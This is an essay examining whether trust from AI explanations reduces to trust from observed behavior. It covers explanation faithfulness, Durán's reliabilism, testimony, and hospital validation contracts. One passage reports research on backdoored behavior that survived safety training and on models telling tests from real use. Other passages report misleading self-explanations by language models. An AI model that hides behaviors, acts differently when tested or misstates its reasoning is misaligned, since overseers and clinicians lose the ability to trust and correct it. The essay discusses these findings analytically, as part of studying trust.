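# Whether trust from AI explanations collapses into trust from observed behavior

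## Two grounds for trusting an AI system

People who rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually cannot check each of its answers, so they have to decide how far to trust it. They tend to justify their trust either by looking at how the system reached an answer and finding the reasoning sound, or by pointing to its good performance so far. Explainable AI research develops ways of showing people why a system produced a given output, and papers in the field often name trust as the purpose. This presupposes that sound reasoning is a ground for trust in its own right, which is open to doubt because an explanation is usually another output of a machine, and someone has to find out whether such outputs are accurate. If the only way to find out is to watch how the machine behaves, then trust in its reasoning may be no different from trust in its behavior.

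The usual terms for the two grounds come from Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They observed that papers on explainable AI often appealed to trust but seldom defined it, and they set out to do so.

### Trust, contracts and warrant

The starting point is a definition from sociology: one person trusts another when she believes that the other will act in her best interest and accepts vulnerability to what the other does. Trust lets her anticipate the other's behavior, and it applies only when something is at stake. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score takes a risk, since a wrong score may leave the bank with a bad debt. Someone who already knows the answer takes no risk by asking the system, so asking her in an experiment whether she trusts it measures something other than trust.

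"Best interest" is too vague for a machine, so Jacovi and colleagues borrow the idea of a contract from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant. A contract is the specific thing that a user trusts the system to do. The same system can keep a contract to diagnose correctly while breaking a contract not to discriminate by race. Trusting an AI system means believing that it will keep a given contract and accepting the risk that it will not.

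Even "trust that the model is correct" needs clarifying. Jacovi and colleagues imagine two systems that each answer a yes-or-no question correctly half of the time. One guesses at random, while the other is right more often about some groups of people than about others, and an explanation reveals this pattern. The two are equally accurate, but the second is more useful because the user knows when to rely on it. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, accept this benefit but question how the example is described. The explanation does not change the system's accuracy; at best it improves how a person uses the system. It is therefore unclear whether the example concerns the user's trust in the system or the public's trust in the system and its user together. A table of test results broken down by group would also have shown the pattern, without any explanation.

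A system is trustworthy, in this vocabulary, if it is capable of keeping the contract. Trust is warranted if that capability causes it, so that changing the capability would change the trust. The contrast case is a polished interface. Good interfaces and good predictions often go together, because a well-funded project can pay for both. But a doctor who trusts a diagnostic tool for its interface would go on trusting it if someone quietly degraded the predictions. Her trust is unwarranted even if the tool happens to be excellent and never lets her down. (Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for warrant in just this way, by altering the system and seeing whether trust moves.)

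Ferrario and Loi point out that philosophers use "warrant" differently. In epistemology, it is commonly whatever separates knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be true. Here it means only a causal dependence, though the two senses are related, since a belief that depends on the facts is not true by luck. Trust can be warranted without a good reason. Ferrario and Loi describe a physician who stops checking a tool's results because a new feature shows him summary statistics about its training data, and they count his trust as warranted but unjustified.

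Not everyone who studies trust in AI favors the causal notion. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definition of well-placed trust. They call trust appropriate when the user's belief about the system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness, however the belief came about. By that definition, the doctor charmed by the interface may trust the system appropriately. The causal notion is more useful for deciding whether explanations are a separate ground for trust, because it concerns what the trust depends on.

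### Sound reasoning and a good record

Intrinsic trust is trust that a user gains from the system's reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues hold that the user must understand the system's true reasoning process, and that this process must match the user's existing idea of good reasoning. They give the example of a doctor who seems more trustworthy because she cites respectable studies to support her claims.

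Understanding how a system works gives a user no reason to trust it unless its method matches something the user believes about how the task should be done. A layperson can trace every branch of a small decision tree (a flowchart of questions ending in an answer) that performs an expert task and still have no idea whether those are the right questions. The match can be modest. If a user believes only that the number of commas in a text should not affect how a system classifies it, learning that it has no effect is a small reason to trust the system.

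The doctor who cites studies is the standard example of trust based on explanation, but it also includes some trust based on observed behavior. Jacovi and colleagues allow that the patient need not understand the studies, as long as they are respectable and their claims agree with the doctor's. But a patient who knows only that a study is respectable is relying on the reputation of a journal or a research group, and a reputation is much closer to a track record than to an argument.

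The other kind is extrinsic trust, which comes from how the system behaves. A patient may trust a doctor this way because she has a long history of correct diagnoses, or a degree from a school known for rigorous examinations, while knowing nothing about how she thinks. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme. It requires both a trustworthy system and a trustworthy evaluation, one that only a system capable of keeping the contract could pass. The evaluation may consist of test cases with known answers, results collected once the system is in use, or an expert's verdict.

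Any of these can mislead. The "known" answers may be wrong, or the people who use the system next year may differ from those in the test. The measure may also fail to capture what the contract requires. For example, statisticians have several formal measures of fairness, each of which captures a different part of what people mean by the word. No system can satisfy all of them, and a system that passes on one can still break a contract to be fair.

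Jacovi and colleagues connect the two kinds of trust causally. On their account, the right sort of reasoning makes a system trustworthy, and trustworthiness produces good behavior. Intrinsic trust is based on the reasoning and extrinsic trust on the behavior. Each can be warranted because reasoning and behavior are both causally tied to trustworthiness. If this account is right, the two grounds are different evidence for the same property, just as a patient's long history of smoking and the shadow on his scan are different evidence for the same disease.

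They conclude that, because tests and expert authority supply only extrinsic trust, explanation "seems to be uniquely positioned" to give general users intrinsic trust. This may partly account for the interest in explainable AI.

Kelly (2026) has since applied the distinction to medicine. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* argues that interpretable results get clinicians to engage with a system, but whether a hospital should deploy it depends on evidence of its performance on real patients. Kelly's definition of intrinsic trust is looser than the original: the sense of trust clinicians gain when a system's outputs are interpretable and agree with clinical reasoning. It omits the source of the difficulty, the requirement that the clinician understand the system's true process.

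### The process and the account of it

In one task from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a short description of a patient and answers whether the patient has heart disease. One description is of a man between 40 and 50 with chest pain of a kind that doctors do not associate with the heart. His blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar are normal, and one segment of his heart trace is flat. Suppose the model answers that he does not have heart disease and gives his age as the deciding factor.

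A physician finds this explanation sensible because she too would worry less about a younger man. She seems to have intrinsic trust, but she has read only a sentence about the model's process, and the first condition requires the process itself. Age may have determined the answer, or the model may have reacted to the type of chest pain and produced a sentence about age because such sentences are common in medical writing. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, two patients differ only in age and the model's answer switches between them, so age did make a difference and an accurate explanation ought to mention it. The physician has only one patient and one sentence, so she cannot make that comparison.

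The account could have come from somewhere other than the model's own text. There are four main sources:

- A language model can write the explanation itself, either as a self-explanation of its answer or as stated reasoning, the steps it writes before answering, which researchers also call chain of thought.
- Tools such as LIME and SHAP fit a simple model to the complicated one's outputs on inputs close to this patient's, so that a user can read off how much weight age seems to carry.
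- Researchers can open up the network and look for the internal features and circuits that produced the answer, a line of work that Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, surveys.
- A hospital can use a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree with a visible branch for age, though as Ferrario and Loi remark, a tree with a thousand nodes is hardly readable any more.

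Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable, so that its explanation and its process are the same thing, needs checking like any other. For example, researchers had treated attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some words of its input than to others, as an explanation a person could read directly, but later studies cast doubt on that.

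The physician has reason to want an account of how the model works even if its record is good, because the record is short compared with what she wants to know. Observed behavior is the finite set of outputs that people have seen. What the system would do in all circumstances is a far larger set, which includes its output for the next patient. Suppose the older patients in a test group also have higher cholesterol. A model that goes by age and a model that goes by cholesterol could agree on all of them and then disagree about a young woman with high cholesterol. If the physician knew which model she had, she would know something about what it would do for patients on whom nobody has tried it.

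The same gap appears in work on the safety of language models. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Aristotle's idea of settled character to these systems, argues that outputs under sampled conditions do not single out the dispositions that produced them. It cites experiments in which researchers deliberately hid a behavior in a model and the behavior survived further training of the kind meant to remove it. It has also become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so a model's test record may be a poor guide to its behavior on the ward.

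An explanation helps with this only if it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote can be attached to a separate model whose workings it has no access to. Its explanations will read well, but nothing guarantees that they match the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that she takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing she could receive, because it carries legal weight and gives her no reason to look further.

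An explanation can improve people's decisions and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons for an answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they would believe the answers with better-looking reasons. By the causal definition, their trust looks warranted, since it rises and falls with the correctness of the answers. But it is not intrinsic, because the highlights only signal whether an answer is reliable, and users learn nothing from them about how the system works.

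*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models are good at producing explanations that seem logical to users, and that the demand for friendlier explanations may make them less faithful. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) found cases where a model's explanation of its answer to a medical question was misleading about which evidence had influenced that answer. Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it always loses something, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a perfectly faithful one will probably never be found. They would settle for knowing when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

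The physician can judge plausibility, one of the two conditions of intrinsic trust, by reading the explanation. She knows what good reasoning about heart disease looks like, and she can see that "his age decided it" fits. Whether age did decide it is a question of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot answer that question by looking at the explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not have needed one. Researchers face much the same problem because, as Sun notes, nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly. They therefore assess faithfulness through proxies, many of which involve changing the input and watching what the model does.

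## The argument that explanations are judged by behavior

If people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, they have to find out some other way, and the obvious way is to watch what the system does. A skeptic can build on this to argue that intrinsic trust is really extrinsic trust at one remove:

1. The user does not see the process that produced the system's answer. She receives an explanation of it.
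2. The explanation is an output, either of the system itself or of a separate tool.
3. An output warrants belief only if its source is reliable.
4. People find out whether a source is reliable only by observing its behavior.
5. So trust that comes from explanations rests on trust that comes from observed behavior.

For example, the physician with the heart-disease model has only a sentence naming the patient's age, which the model wrote just as it wrote the diagnosis. She has reason to believe the sentence only if the model is usually right about what decides its answers, and to learn that, someone has to change patients' ages and see whether its diagnoses change. This check is worth wanting because Mayne and colleagues found that, depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of self-explanations were highly misleading, meaning that five other models read the explanation and all wrongly predicted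 the original model's answer to a similar case.

Each step except the second has serious opponents. People who favor simple models reject premise 1, because the user of a short decision tree can see the process itself. Researchers who study the internals of large networks also reject it, although a clinician usually has to take their findings on trust. Premise 3 looks wrong for explanations that readers can check themselves. A mathematician who follows every line of a proof does not need to know whether its author is reliable. Anyone who thinks we can learn how reliable a device is from how it was built will reject premise 4.

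There is also a gap between premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 requires that the source be reliable, while premise 4 concerns how anyone finds that out. To reach the conclusion, the skeptic needs the stronger claim that an output warrants belief only if the user, or someone she relies on, has evidence that its source is reliable. Reliabilism in its original form denies this, holding that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer knows nothing about the process. A strict reliabilist would therefore say that the physician may be justified in believing a reliably produced explanation that nobody has tested.

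### Three claims in one conclusion

The words "rests on" in the conclusion can carry three different claims:

- The dependence claim is that an explanation warrants trust only if observed behavior shows that its source is reliable.
- The redundancy claim is that once observed behavior is taken into account, an explanation adds no further warrant.
- The identity claim is that an explanation has nothing to be right about except how the system would behave.

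Suppose the hospital has checked 200 of the model's self-explanations by changing the factor each one named and rerunning the model, and the answer switched 180 times. The physician's trust in the sentence about age now depends a good deal on those checks. If the answer had switched only 100 times, she should trust the sentence less. The premises, if true, do establish that trust in an explanation depends on observed behavior in this way.

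The premises do not establish that explanations are redundant. The 200 checks did not include the new patient or the model's explanation of his case. Before reading that explanation, the physician knew that the factor the model names matters about nine times in ten. After reading it, she also has reason to expect that the model would have answered differently for an older man with the same test results. The checks alone could not have given her that reason, because they do not reveal which factor mattered in his case. An observer who had studied the model's past answers might have guessed "age" anyway, but how well observers can guess is an empirical question that the premises do not address.

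The premises give even less support to the identity claim. Suppose two models give the same answer for every possible patient. One compares the patient's age with a cut-off. The other uses age to estimate how stiff the patient's arteries are, and bases its answer on that estimate. The statement that the model estimates arterial stiffness would be false for the first model and accurate for the second, although no test of their answers could distinguish them. To explain this difference away, defenders of the identity claim need a theory of what explanations are about, but the premises concern only how people find out whether a source is reliable. Astronomers learn about the sun's core from what reaches their instruments, but their claims are about the core.

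Even the claim that trust in explanations depends on observed behavior is weaker than it may sound, because a model's record of explaining its answers well is separate from its record of diagnosing correctly. A model that is right about heart disease 95% of the time may explain its answers badly, and a hospital could know a great deal about the model's accuracy without knowing anything about the quality of its explanations.

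### The regress and the circle

The philosopher Juan Durán has given the fullest version of the argument. He argues against transparency, by which he means any method that links a system's internal workings to its outputs in order to justify believing those outputs. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) says that transparency justifies a person in believing an algorithm's output if and only if two conditions hold. First, someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm arrived at the output. Second, the person has reasons or evidence for believing that the algorithm really took that path. If a program predicts flu, for example, the tool LIME may list "sneeze" and "headache" as counting toward the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it. The list meets the first condition, but the second is the problem.

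Durán's attack on transparency goes back to *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), which he wrote with the bioethicist Karin Jongsma. The paper considers an algorithm A that classifies skin lesions and a second algorithm P that is meant to make A interpretable by relating a mole's size, shape and color to A's verdicts. A supporter of transparency who relies on P has only an appealing heatmap or decision tree and her belief that it shows how A works. P might group cases in a biased way or leave out variables that matter, and for all she knows, it is as opaque as A. If she needed transparency to trust A, she also needs it to trust P, so adding P only moves the problem from one algorithm to the other.

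In his slides for the talk *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, Durán carries the regress further. A third algorithm accounts for P, a fourth accounts for the third, and so on. If every belief in the series needs another to justify it, none is ever justified. He then considers three ways a defender of transparency might stop the regress. She could use a second algorithm so simple that it needs no explaining, use a general-purpose tool such as LIME, or do without a second algorithm and make A itself readable, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for medicine.

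Durán's other objection is meant to block these ways out. An abstract in Durán's *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos* calls the problem bootstrapping, the philosopher's term for using a source to establish its own reliability. Durán (2023) argues in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* that justifying a network's output by citing the functions that computed it is circular. His slides illustrate the point with saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that count toward a classification. A network can supply one map as evidence that a picture shows a husky and another as evidence that the same picture shows a flute, and the maps give no reason to prefer either classification.

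The circularity objection works against someone who treats an account of the computation as proof that the answer is true. It is much weaker against intrinsic trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it, because they also require the reasoning to match what the user already believes about good reasoning. The physician knows from medicine, not from the model, that heart disease becomes more common with age, so her comparison isn't circular. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that an explanation might reveal whether a system used features that mean something to specialists. He also discusses "contextual transparency," which combines facts about a system's internals with knowledge of its surroundings.

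He answers that the defender of contextual transparency must show how outside knowledge helps without becoming the main source of justification. If it does become the main source, he thinks, the defender has given up on transparency and should say so. That may be fair to someone who wants justification to come from the algorithm alone, but a physician doesn't have to want that. She can accept that most of the justification comes from medical knowledge and still learn something from being told, accurately, that the model relied on age.

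### Reliability indicators

Durán would replace transparency with computational reliabilism, which descends from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism. Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Nico Formanek adapted this idea to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI. On their view, staff who use a black-box program to calculate chemotherapy doses are justified in trusting a dose because a reliable algorithm computed it, even if they don't know how.

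Under the 2026 definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if most of its outputs are true (or scientifically valid, or accurate as representations). For this, its makers must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it according to reliability indicators, which are the methods, skills and practices that make a system reliable or give people grounds for calling it reliable. Durán sorts these indicators into three types.

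Technical performance includes accuracy and error rates, as well as data handling, the choice of architecture and the treatment of errors. One way to check a program that forecasts the course of a disease is to compare its forecasts with the records of similar earlier patients. The software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing. The machine had cryptic error messages, poorly trained operators and no backup mechanism to protect patients from software bugs. Durán treats each of these as an indicator of unreliability.

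Scientific practice concerns how far the system incorporates accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge. Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, which searched biomedical data early in the Covid-19 pandemic and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment. The system drew on known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs. He contrasts it with an imaginary system that proposes a drug by finding patterns in data without this knowledge. Researchers would have less justification for believing the second system's proposal, at least until they had related it to what they know about the disease and run clinical trials. Incorporating expertise can also make a system reliable in only one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local clinicians when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark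 tried it.

In social assessment, scientists and others debate a system's results and accept or reject them. After the baricitinib proposal, other researchers warned that the drug might weaken the body's defenses against viruses and harm patients with poor immunity. The team behind the proposal accepted limits on when to rely on the system and added new functions to it. In another of Durán's cases, a neural network rated asthmatic patients with pneumonia as low risk. The statistics were accurate, but physicians assumed that the network was comparing patients who receive the same care, when care varies with a patient's background. Durán concludes that good performance and sound science, even together, are not enough for reliability.

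Scientific practice and social assessment both go well beyond a track record, and Durán says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record." In his 2023 manuscript he still described the view as frequentist, meaning that reliability depended on how often a system gets things right. In the 2026 chapter he instead describes reliability as a propensity, meaning what the system would usually do over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up. He compares this with trust in a microscope. People trust it partly because its makers applied the laws of optics, partly because its users know what they are looking at, and partly because a scientific community can judge what those users report.

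So the philosopher who has argued hardest against transparency does not accept premise 4. He agrees with the skeptic that an explanation is one more output in need of support, but he does not think observed behavior is the only support available. People believe the laws of optics because of observations too, as a skeptic could point out, but those are observations of light and lenses in general. The dependence claim is about the behavior of the particular source, which here means the outputs of this microscope.

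His reliabilism does not make explanations useless either. To find out whether a system incorporates sound medical knowledge, someone has to know something about how it works. In 2021, Durán and Jongsma added transparency to the list of indicators, calling it necessary but not sufficient, and left open how it would combine with the others. Durán later argued that transparency should be abandoned as a way of justifying belief in an algorithm's outputs. The earlier position seems easier to defend. If expert knowledge and scientific debate can contribute to a judgment of reliability without settling it, a well-tested explanation presumably can too.

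### Objections to reliabilism

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several replies to the 2021 article. One of them, *Transparent AI*, welcomed an openly reliabilist approach and the separation of questions about knowledge from questions about ethics, but objected to the account as a whole. Its subtitle, "reliabilist and proud," hints at a response that reliabilists will find hard to reject. Durán and Jongsma insist that the explaining algorithm P must be transparent before anyone can rely on it, but they require only reliability of A. If P has to meet the same standard as A, the regress stops at the first step, because we can test P and believe its explanations if it proves reliable. The regress is then a problem for people who think that only transparency can justify belief, but it gives reliabilists no reason to reject explanations.

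Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, maintained that their view avoids the regress because it never requires anyone to look inside the algorithm. They conceded that they had neither a complete list of indicators nor a ranking of them. When Thomas Grote raised uncertainty quantification, in which a system estimates how unsure it is of an answer, they were willing to count it as a further indicator, but not one that could secure trust by itself. They also agreed with Lang, another respondent, that physicians should not have to be programmers. A physician should, however, understand the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure, and the latter looks very much like a demand for plausible reasons.

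It is doubtful that the indicators escape the regress. A validation study also relies on a process, in which people label cases and software computes scores, and someone can ask why that process should be trusted. Morandín (2026) connects the justification of algorithms with Agrippa's trilemma, the ancient observation that a chain of reasons must go on forever, return to its starting point or stop at something with no reason behind it. Morandín looks for justification in a social and technical system that people can hold to account and correct, without expecting complete transparency. But if the trilemma applies to everything, it cannot show that explanations are harder to justify than test results.

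A strict reliabilist could dismiss this, because on that theory the process only has to be reliable, not proven reliable. Durán cannot dismiss it so easily. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that computational reliabilism, as Durán and Formanek set it out, also requires people to give explicit reasons for thinking that a process is reliable. This requirement makes sense for a theory meant to guide hospitals, since they cannot act on reliability that nobody knows about. But it makes justification depend partly on the reasons a user can give, which Durán had hoped to avoid. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises related problems, including how warrant passes from the indicators to the output, and whether anyone can assess a device's reliability without considering its internal features.

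Schmidt and Blatt add that reliability depends on who is using the system. A rescue robot's screen may show "door, 100%." A novice concludes that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the robot's limitations is more cautious, so the same output leads to reliable beliefs in the developer but not in the novice. The reliability required also depends on the stakes, and an error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations is too high for a bomb search. (Paul Humphreys has argued that rare but grave errors should end reliance on an algorithm, a challenge that Durán answers in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*.) Most users cannot assess any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt would have them rely on certification by institutions with the necessary expertise.

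Another objection is that justified belief is not enough to justify action. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* observes that people tend to be reliabilists about machine learning without noticing it, and argues that where a use needs moral justification, human procedures must form a "wrapper" around the machine's outputs. Durán and Jongsma agree that reliability does not settle what to do. They describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Physicians who all trust the prediction and put safety first can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill.

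This complaint does not refute the claim about belief, but it points to a use for explanations that accuracy figures do not serve. In an example from Durán's slides, a classifier trained on arrest data flagged a man who had no history of drug use or smoking, two strong predictors of arrest. Changing the inputs and measuring the effect on the result showed that his race, age and gender had mattered most. If the contract is not to discriminate by race, people are trusting the system to decide on acceptable grounds as well as to be accurate. A high accuracy score would not have shown him that the classifier had broken that contract.

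### Extrinsic trust in the hospital

The practical case for relying on behavior is strong in health care, and it does not depend on a regress argument. Kelly turns the demand for evidence of performance into three promises that a vendor makes and a hospital can check. The "contract" here is a professional agreement about evidence and oversight, and it does not settle legal liability.

The reliability promise is that the system's stated confidence is accurate. Of the patients it gives a 30% risk, about 30% should turn out to have the disease. The scope and equity promise is that the vendor states which patients and settings the system is for and shows that it works for relevant groups of those patients, such as those defined by age, sex or ethnicity. Kelly acknowledges that some combinations of these groups will be too small to analyze. The shift and uncertainty promise is that the system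 reports more uncertainty as patients become less like those in its training data and, where appropriate, hands the decision to a person.

Each promise comes with required evidence, someone to check it and a consequence for breaking it. The vendor supplies performance figures, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify them. They repeat the check every year and whenever the model is updated or the mix of patients changes. If the figures have drifted materially from those at deployment, the hospital may have the system recalibrated or retrained, or suspend it. Many of these measures have no accepted threshold, so each hospital has to decide how much drift is too much.

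None of this requires the redundancy claim. Kelly asks what should justify a hospital in deploying a system, and a hospital can insist on validation while its physicians continue to learn from explanations. The shift and uncertainty promise suggests how they might do so. An uncertainty score, like a self-explanation, is a system's output about its own answer. The hospital believes the score because someone has compared earlier scores with outcomes, and it then uses the score to decide about a patient whose outcome nobody yet knows.

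## Whether needing a track record makes an explanation redundant

A hospital treats an AI system as a measuring instrument when it checks the system's uncertainty scores against outcomes and then relies on a score for a new patient. Laboratories do the same with microscopes. A technician first looks at a glass slide ruled with lines known to be a hundredth of a millimeter apart. If the lines appear where they should, she puts a drop of blood under the lens and believes what she sees. Her belief depends on the calibration, but she still has to look at the blood to learn what is in it.

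The redundancy claim denies that explanations work like this. Let R stand for the system being right about a new patient, B for everything people have observed of its behavior, and E for its explanation of the new answer. (B has to leave out E itself. A written explanation is an output too, so the claim would otherwise be trivially true.) The redundancy claim is that, for any explanation the system might give,

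P(R | B, E) = P(R | B).

If the track record makes an explanation redundant, someone who knows the record should be exactly as confident after reading the explanation as before. The dependence claim, that people must learn from the record how much the explanation should count, is much weaker, because it still allows the explanation to change their confidence by any amount.

It is less clear that a tested source of explanations resembles a microscope. Scientists have often relied on physical instruments before they understood them. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how the lenses in their telescopes magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his. Alchemists judged acidity with litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. These instruments worked because the same physical process operates on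 every sample. Mercury expands at the same rate whether or not anybody knows the temperature, so once tests have shown the conditions in which a thermometer works, its users can rely on the mercury to behave the same way in those conditions.

A deep neural network has no such process connecting it to the patient. It calculates its output with a function learned from data. A computer simulation also calculates, but its makers know which mathematical principles it follows and where those principles apply. People can read every number inside a network without knowing what principles, if any, its calculation follows, so they cannot tell where the network will stop working. Duede concludes that good results on test cases cannot by themselves justify belief in a network's reliability. He cites evidence that networks with equally good test results can behave very differently in use. He adds that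 in many fields freak events are fairly common, and a test set can include only a few of the possible kinds.

The same worry applies to self-explanations. Nobody knows of a fixed process that leads from a model's computation to its sentence about that computation, so 200 successful checks of its explanations for past patients support less than 200 successful calibrations of a microscope would. But the worry applies equally to the model's diagnoses. A skeptic who expects a model with a 95% record to be right about the next patient is already extrapolating from a network's past behavior. If she accepts that extrapolation but rejects the one about explanations, she needs a reason to think that a track record is a worse guide to explanations than to diagnoses. Duede himself believes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, partly through techniques that study a model experimentally,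 as they would study anything else they did not design.

### Believing what one is told

Self-explanations come in words, so testimony may be a closer comparison than microscopy. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what justifies believing what other people say. In his 1748 discussion of miracles, David Hume held that confidence in a report comes only from having observed that such reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces the justification for believing a speaker to observation and inference.

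Thomas Reid disagreed. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and he observed that children, who have the least experience, believe most readily. C. A. J. Coady revived this position in *Testimony* (1992), arguing that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of the reports she accepts. A reductionist who appeals to the experience of humanity in general still relies on testimony, because that is how each person knows about most of that experience. Anti-reductionists like Reid and Coady conclude that a hearer may believe a speaker unless she has reason for doubt.

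Reductionists and anti-reductionists about testimony disagree about something like the dependence claim, but neither side thinks that needing a track record would make testimony redundant. A juror who follows Hume believes a witness only because such witnesses have usually been right, but the juror still learns from the testimony who was in the house that night. If the anti-reductionists are right that we can trust testimony by default, and that default extends to AI systems, then even the dependence claim is false.

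An argument for extending the default to language models can start from Coady's point that nobody could learn a language whose speakers' reports had no connection with the facts. On this view, we can understand speech only because speakers are right much of the time. Language models learned to write from human text. Someone might therefore argue that if a user can understand a model's sentences, those sentences belong to a practice in which people mostly assert what is true, and she may believe them until she has a reason to doubt them.

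This argument moves too quickly from meaning to truth. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask what makes an AI system's output mean anything. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's structure, its training and the calculations for her case, but she still wonders what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer partly in facts outside the machine, such as the network's causal history. Even if they are right, and a number or a sentence can be a meaningful report without anyone having intended it, the score may still be wrong. A self-explanation is in a worse position, because "his age decided it" could get its meaning entirely from how people write about patients, which need not have any connection to what the model computed.

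There are also reasons to think the default does not extend to machines at all. Reid's principle concerns creatures with a natural tendency to tell the truth. Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust an AI system in the full sense, because it has no goodwill toward the user and nobody can hold it responsible. Duede objects on independent grounds. He argues that experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they claim, and that other experts can examine those reasons. A physicist may take a mathematician's word for a theorem because the mathematician is well regarded and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. But the mathematician's reputation is only an indirect reason to believe that a good proof exists. According to the philosopher John Hardwig, a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence.

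Duede thinks the chain has no such end with a neural network, because nobody can examine the network's reasons, even if it has any. Tools that highlight the important parts of an input only estimate how the output would change if the input did, and people then have to infer what the network was responding to. Scientists normally learn a colleague's reasons by asking her, not by estimating how she would have answered a different question. People can now ask a language model too, but then they need to know whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its answer.

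The case against trusting by default seems stronger for self-explanations. Even if models began with default trust, specific reasons for doubt would override it, and the rate of highly misleading self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues measured is such a reason. A physician who knows that rate should want some evidence about the particular model before she believes what it writes about itself, so the dependence claim still holds in practice.

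### A system that is right half the time

The two systems with 50% accuracy that Jacovi and colleagues imagined can show how much an explanation adds to a track record. Suppose a credit-scoring system judges 1,000 applicants, 500 from cities and 500 from the country. It correctly judges 80% of the city applicants and 20% of the country applicants, or 400 plus 100, so its overall accuracy is 50%. A loan officer who knows only that total has no reason to trust the system more than a coin toss.

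Then the officer learns from an explanation that the system relies on a sign of wealth that works only in cities. If she uses the system only for city applicants, she will be right about 400 of the 500. If its verdicts are simply yes or no, she can also reverse them for country applicants and be right about 800 of the 1,000. For a city applicant, P(R | B) was 0.5 and P(R | B, E) is 0.8, so the explanation was not redundant.

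But the explanation was informative only because the officer had looked at the record crudely. If she had sorted the same 1,000 results into city and country, she would already have had the 80% and the 20% from B, and the explanation could not have improved on them. Jacovi and colleagues mention that well-calibrated probabilities, which tell the user how likely each answer is to be right, can have the same effect. Whether an explanation is redundant therefore depends on how people have already analyzed the record.

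The officer needs some idea of what to sort the results by. Suppose the bank records 20 yes-or-no features of each applicant, and the system is right 80% of the time when two particular features agree and 20% of the time when they differ. If the features are independent and each is yes half the time, sorting by any single feature will show 50% accuracy in both groups. The pattern appears only when the officer sorts by the right pair, and there are 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2). If the pattern involved three features, there would be 1,140 possible combinations.

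A computer can test all 190 pairs in a moment, so the difficulty is mainly statistical. If no pair matters and an analyst tests every one at the usual 5% threshold, she should expect nine or ten to look significant by chance. To prevent this, she could accept only results that would occur by chance about once in 3,800 tests. A gap between 80% and 20% in 1,000 cases would easily pass, but a smaller gap or a shorter record might not. If an explanation names the right pair, she can run one test instead of 190 and needs far less evidence.

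The explanation is even more valuable when nobody has recorded the relevant feature. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recalls a well-known image classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on snow in the background, so it mistook huskies photographed in snow for wolves. Its makers could have sorted its results by breed, coat or lighting without finding the error. A map of the pixels that influenced the classification highlights the snow, and anyone can then test the classifier on pictures with and without it.

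An explanation used in this way does not have to be perfectly faithful. It can be useful if it is right about the snow but wrong about much else. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that an approximate model can help people understand an opaque one even though it is literally false, much as idealizations help scientists understand nature.

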